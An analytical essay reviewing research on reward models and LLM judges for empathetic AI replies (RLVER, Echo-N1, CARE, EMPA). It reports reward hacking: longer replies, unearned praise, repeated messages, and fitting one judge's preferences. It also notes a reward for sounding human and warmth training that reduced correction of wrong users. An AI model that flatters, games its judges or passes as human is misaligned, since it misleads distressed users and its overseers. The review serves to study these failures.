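Onlookers often find AI replies more empathetic than human ones. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum and had health professionals compare ChatGPT's answers with doctors' answers. The raters called 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, against 5 per cent of the doctors'. However, ChatGPT's answers were four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers replying to strangers. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert human crisis responders* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht found that raters preferred AI replies to those of expert crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from an AI.

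People seem to care more about who wrote a reply when they are the ones receiving it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a situation of their own and sent them a response. AI responses made people feel more heard than human ones did, but people felt less heard when they knew an AI had written the response.

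*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of telling people that a reply came from a person rather than an AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to a person. Participants rated those replies as more empathic and supportive. This difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling or care.

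People's ratings of empathy depend on both how well the words fit the situation and whether the reader believes that somebody cares. A reward model scores only the words, so training can improve their fit but cannot provide somebody who cares. People also usually rate a reply right after reading it, before they can know whether it helped.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

If real recipients are hard to reach, a developer can simulate them. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 play a distressed user while another language model learned to comfort that user. Each simulated user has a personality, a detailed story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen or to look critically at what went wrong.

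The policy replies to the user's opening message. The simulator then reasons about how this particular person would take the reply, moves an emotion score up or down on a scale from 0 to 100, and writes the user's next message in the new mood. The conversation stops at a turn limit or when the score hits zero. If the last score is e_T, the reward for the whole conversation is

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

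Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as the policy on 500 scenarios, then tested it on 100 others and on everyday chat. In the table, success means the user's emotion score reached the top of the scale, and failure means it ended below 10.

| | Emotional support score | Success | Failure | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
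| RLVER, replying directly | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| RLVER, reasoning before each reply | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on emotional support but remained far behind it on everyday chat. Its maths score fell by only about a point. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the new test scenarios could show whether the model had memorised answers, but not whether it had learned to please DeepSeek-V3 in particular.

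Wang and colleagues use the word "verifiable" loosely to describe the reward. A developer can read the simulator's reasons for changing the score, but no fact about a real person confirms them. The researchers also cite a strong correlation between the simulator's scores and a psychological questionnaire about relationships, which is useful evidence, but only about the conversations on which it was measured.

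### What the simulated users wanted

RLVER reports no reward exploitation, based mainly on reply length. The version that reasons before replying initially wrote shorter replies than the version that doesn't, and its replies grew longer only after its scores were already high. This is a fair argument against padding, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

Flattery is harder to rule out because some of the simulated users wanted it. Of the 500 in training, 66 had the hidden intention of hearing that they were not at fault, and 57 wanted sincere praise for what they had done. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, agreement or praise was the right answer by design, and the reward did not check whether the user deserved it. Praise became much more common during training.

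Another 184 users wanted advice, a critical analysis of the problem or an explanation of other people's behaviour, but advice and problem analysis stayed rare throughout. This may be because the simulator could, according to Wang and colleagues, respond well to general encouragement even when a reply missed the user's goal.

They also built a more reserved user, who revealed less and warmed only to replies that addressed the hidden intention. It accepted 33 per cent of supportive moves, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary version. The best model scored 79.2 with the ordinary user but 59.6 with the reserved one. Training against the reserved user produced a worse model, which scored 66.4 and 44.7 on the same two tests. The researchers suggest that a policy learns little when it rarely receives a reward. A model learns faster from an easier user, though part of what it learns may be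 to offer generic comfort.

### When stated preferences mislead

The developer gives a simulated user a fixed wish. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), who build AI companions at NatureSelect, argue in *Echo-N1* that what real people want from a sympathetic reply changes with recent events, health and mood. A user may sincerely report liking enthusiastic, expressive replies, then prefer calm and practical ones during a stressful week. A reward model trained on the stated preference would keep rewarding enthusiasm.

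They also distrust third-party raters, who tend to judge a reply meant for someone else by whether they would have liked it themselves. Instead, they infer the user's present needs from the recent conversation.

The argument is plausible, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not test it by comparing replies based on stated wishes with replies based on inferred ones. There is also evidence against relying on inference. Participants in the PRISM-X study preferred systems that asked them what they wanted, and language models' guesses about real users are often wrong. A developer who accepts that moods change could still have the system ask, "Do you want suggestions, or would you rather just talk?", since this asks what the user wants now and does not rely on a profile that may be out of date.

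In Echo-N1, a 32-billion-parameter judge reads the conversation, works out what the user seems to need, and compares the policy's reply with a middling reference reply written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second judge decides whether the reply sounds human. With each bracket worth 1 if true and 0 if false, the reward is

$$R = [\text{judge prefers the reply to the reference}] + [\text{reply sounds human}]$$

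The labelling studies point to a problem with the second term. People rate a reply as more empathic when they think a person wrote it, so a model could get higher ratings by being mistaken for a human.

The team built the empathy judge's training data from conversations between pairs of paid annotators, some lasting several days. Gemini inferred what a speaker needed and wrote replies at different levels of quality, and the annotator who had produced the conversation checked the results. This makes the labels closer to the recipient's own view than ordinary transcript ratings are, although annotators paid to chat may not be in distress.

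### The more accurate reward model did worse

The most useful results in *Echo-N1* concern reward exploitation. The researchers compared their empathy judge, which reasons before giving a verdict, with WorldPM, an ordinary reward model that outputs a score. They also compared two versions of their judge of whether text sounds human, one given only the reply and the other given the conversation as well.

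| Reward model | Accuracy, main test | Accuracy, harder test | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy: WorldPM | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies soon grew to the length limit |
| Empathy: reasoning judge | 93.3% | 69.0% | Reward rose steadily |
| Human-sounding: reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% | Replies sounded natural but ignored logic |
| Human-sounding: with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Better balance, used for the final model |

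In both comparisons, training against the more accurate reward model gave worse results. WorldPM had learned to score longer replies higher, because the preferred replies in its training data were usually longer. This helped it identify the preferred reply in existing pairs, but it also meant that the policy could raise its reward by writing longer replies.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that exploitation began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000 when WorldPM compared each reply with a reference instead of scoring it alone. Replacing probabilities with a plain yes or no also delayed exploitation. Neither change removed the bias towards longer replies.

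The accuracy figures for empathy are not quite comparable, since the reasoning judge scored a point only if it picked the right reply in both orders of presentation. A steady rise in reward rules out the sudden jump seen with WorldPM, but the policy could still be exploiting the judge slowly.

### Scoring a whole conversation

The finished Echo-N1 model succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, and the model it started from succeeded in none. The team developed the scoring method into a separate test, and CARE, a later training scheme, uses it too. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user's distress as a shortfall in three kinds of support: being understood (cognitive empathy), feeling accepted (affective empathy) and being able to act (proactive empathy).

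If P is the user's current position, with zero meaning balance, and v is what a reply contributes in each of the three dimensions, the reply's useful effect is

$$\Delta E = v \cdot \frac{-P}{\lVert P \rVert}$$

Suppose a user is 3 units short of understanding and 4 units short of acceptance, and needs no encouragement to act. The fraction is then (0.6, 0.8, 0). A reply that adds 2 units of acceptance has an effect of 1.6, while one that adds 2 units of encouragement to act has no effect. A conversation succeeds if the total effect of the replies is large enough and either the user ends near balance or the replies consistently pointed in the right direction.

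An LLM judge supplies v, so the geometry is only as reliable as that judge. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues checked the score by replacing 98 real replies with platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon, and it fell in 82 per cent of cases. That may be good enough for comparing existing models, but the other 18 per cent matter more when the score is used as a reward, because optimisation would push a model towards the hollow replies that score well.

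The choice of judge also weakens Echo-N1's own result. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the 30 conversations after helping to write the training data and writing the reference replies. Even with this judge, the model progressed mostly on understanding and often stayed on the negative side for emotional acceptance, which is odd for a model trained to be empathetic.

### A new rubric at every turn

Echo-N1's judge infers privately what the user needs. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes that step explicit with a method called CARE. Before each reply, an 8-billion-parameter model reads the conversation and writes a new rubric. The rubric weights understanding, validation and encouragement to act, and lists a few criteria for each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then scores the policy's replies on every criterion.

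If w_d is the weight on dimension d, C_d its list of criteria and s_{d,i} the score on criterion i, the reward is

$$r = \sum_d w_d \cdot \frac{1}{|C_d|} \sum_i s_{d,i}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a user is fed up with a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help. The rubric weights encouragement to act at 0.45, understanding at 0.30 and validation at 0.25. Each category has two criteria scored out of 5, and the reply scored 4 and 3 for encouragement to act, 4 and 3 for understanding, and 3 and 2 for validation. Averaging each pair and dividing by 5 gives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, so the reward is 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65.

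Swapping the weights on action and validation would lower it only to 0.61. But CARE compares six replies to the same message under the same rubric and trains the policy towards the better ones, so a small difference in weights can decide which reply scores highest.

### Learning to write the rubric

Huang, Han and colleagues trained the rubric writer first on 1,500 example rubrics by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then on 2,800 human preference pairs. To make the pairs, they took real people's conversations with chat models, stopped them partway, and had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write the next reply. Three raters compared each pair of replies, and the majority vote determined which was preferred. The raters had not taken part in the conversations, so the labels reflect onlookers' preferences.

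A rubric earns a reward when it leads the judge to score the preferred reply higher:

$$r_{\text{pref}} = \sum_d w_d \cdot \frac{1}{|C_d|} \sum_i \tanh\!\left(\frac{s^+_{d,i} - s^-_{d,i}}{0.7}\right)$$

Here s⁺ is the preferred reply's score on a criterion and s⁻ is the other reply's. The tanh function levels off quickly, so a criterion contributes 0.89 if the preferred reply leads by one point and 0.99 if it leads by two. A rubric therefore gains more from scoring the preferred reply higher on many criteria than from widening its lead on one. Smaller bonuses reward valid formatting and weights that match the kinds of support in the preferred reply.

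On 166 held-out pairs, the finished rubrics scored the reply that raters preferred higher in 59 per cent of cases, lower in 29 per cent and the same in 12 per cent. Excluding ties, the scores matched the raters' preferences 67 per cent of the time. Before the rubric writer learned from human preferences, its rubrics matched them 63 per cent of the time, excluding ties, but produced twice as many ties.

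The researchers then trained policies with parts of the method removed, and tested them with simulated users like RLVER's.

| Reward used in training | Score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from an earlier method | 22.9 | 1% |
| Rubrics from before the preference training | 28.2 | 11% |
| Adapted weights, fixed criteria | 41.6 | 1% |
| Adapted criteria, equal weights | 64.2 | 34% |
| Full CARE | 91.4 | 72% |

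Adapting the criteria mattered more than adapting the weights, which fits the small effect of the weights in the leaking-pipe example. The second row is more surprising, because preference training raised agreement with human raters by about four points among separable pairs but more than tripled the policy's score with simulated users. Fewer ties would help, since the policy learns nothing from a tie, but better agreement with people seems unlikely to account for most of the increase.

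Preference training also changed the rubrics' emphasis, so that validation carried the most weight early in a conversation and understanding overtook it around the eighth turn. That order is sensible, but the policy's training conversations lasted only eight turns, so it learned almost entirely from the part where validation led. In the paper's examples, encouragement to act won when a user had a practical problem, but it remained a minor part of the rubrics across the data.

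### One model, three judges

CARE can replace the reward in existing training schemes. Huang, Han and colleagues tried this in RLVER and in MICA, another 2026 method for emotional support, and called the results CARE(R) and CARE(M). The table shows EMPA test scores under three different judges for models that all started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
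|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| RLVER | 26.1 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| MICA | 52.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| CARE(M) | 94.8 | 81.2 | 36.7 |
| CARE(R) | 95.8 | 83.5 | 38.4 |

The same trained model scores 95.8 or 38.4 depending on the judge, and the highest score comes from a model related to the DeepSeek model that supplied its training reward. CARE may therefore have learned to produce responses that DeepSeek models score highly.

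Some of the difference surely comes from how the judges use the scoring scale. With simulated users, CARE(R) averaged 96.5 under GPT-5.5 and 91.4 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet it reached full success in only 30 per cent of conversations under GPT-5.5, compared with 72 per cent under DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 gives many high marks but few perfect ones. EMPA is likely to magnify such differences because it adds up progress over a whole conversation, so a judge that gives slightly less credit for each reply can leave the total below the threshold for success.

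Differences in strictness can't fully explain the judges' scores, however, because a judge that was only stricter would still rank the models in the same order. On this test, RLVER, which trained with a DeepSeek model as its simulated user, beats the original model only under the DeepSeek judge, by about 11 points. Under the other two judges it scores slightly lower than the original, by margins that could be chance.

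The case against CARE is weaker. Its lead over MICA, the best earlier method, is 44 points under DeepSeek, 55 under Gemini and 13 under GPT-5.5, so its largest lead is under a judge that played no part in its training reward. CARE also came first under all three judges on EQBench3, a test using role-play and conversation analysis, and scored higher under Gemini than under DeepSeek. A policy that had learned only DeepSeek's quirks would not produce these results. CARE most likely learned something that all three judges reward, plus an unknown amount that only some of them do.

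Judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people, as the LLM judges of jokes did. Their overall scores here also don't simply measure warmth. CARE(R) scored lower than MICA on EQBench3's separate warmth score under every judge, even though its overall score was higher.

A crossed experiment would separate differences in how strictly evaluators score from differences in what they prefer. Researchers would train one policy with DeepSeek as the evaluator, one with Gemini and one with GPT-5.5, then have all three models score all three policies. A strict evaluator would give every policy lower scores. A policy that had fitted its evaluator's preferences would score unusually well with that evaluator but not with the other two. Huang, Han and colleagues trained with only one evaluator, so their results cannot separate these two effects.

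Models easily learn crude ways to raise a judge's scores. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), conversational models trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details for no reason, ask needless questions and repeat earlier messages word for word. Adding a length-based reward led to other tricks. All of these worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge not used in training.

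### Fifteen human raters

The CARE paper includes a human evaluation in an appendix. Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 conversations from a pool of 50. For each conversation, they chose the best of three replies, one each from CARE(R), MICA and RLVER, without knowing which model had written which.

| | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CARE(R) | 224 | 51.5% |
| RLVER | 107 | 24.6% |
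| MICA | 104 | 23.9% |

The preference for CARE is clear, since an even split among three options would give each model a third, but it is more modest than the automatic scores suggest. If the choices follow the many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model, CARE would beat RLVER in 68 per cent of direct comparisons (224 of 331). The DeepSeek judge gave CARE an EMPA score of 95.8 and RLVER 26.1.

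People also disagreed with the judges about the other two models. With simulated users, all three judges scored MICA well ahead of RLVER (79 to 47 under DeepSeek, for example), but human raters chose the two about equally often. MICA's strength may lie in guiding a long conversation, which a single reply cannot show. The judges may also be detecting a difference that people don't notice.

The study compared only small models trained for empathy. It left out the original Qwen model that all three methods started from, so it does not show how much any of them improved on it. It also left out replies by people. Stronger models may improve less. On EQBench3, CARE added 6.6 points to an 8-billion-parameter model, 5.1 to a 14-billion one and 2.9 to a 32-billion one.

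The raters were also, once again, judging strangers' conversations, and nobody asked the strangers which replies they preferred.

### Outcomes for real users

The published tests of RLVER, Echo-N1 and CARE don't follow real people after the conversation to see whether the help lasted. The researchers checked whether training made the models worse at maths, coding or following instructions, but not whether it made them less willing to correct a sad user who was wrong, as warmth training did. Huang, Han and colleagues warn that a reward that adapts to the user can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and say developers should watch for manipulation and over-reliance.

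A good mood at the end of a conversation is not enough, since people who read flattering advice rated it highly but were less willing to make amends. Trials can follow real users for longer. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to a chatbot for four weeks or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the chatbot group. But people on the waiting list got no help, so the trial cannot show whether a more empathetic chatbot would have worked better than a plainer one.

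To test a reward for empathy, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a model from either before or after training, without telling them which. They would ask how understood people felt straight away, then ask weeks later about their mood, sleep and loneliness, whether they had done what they meant to do, and whether they were seeing more or less of their friends. About 400 people per group would give a good chance of detecting a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Running the trial with several models would also show whether the ones LLM judges rank highest are the ones that leave people better off.
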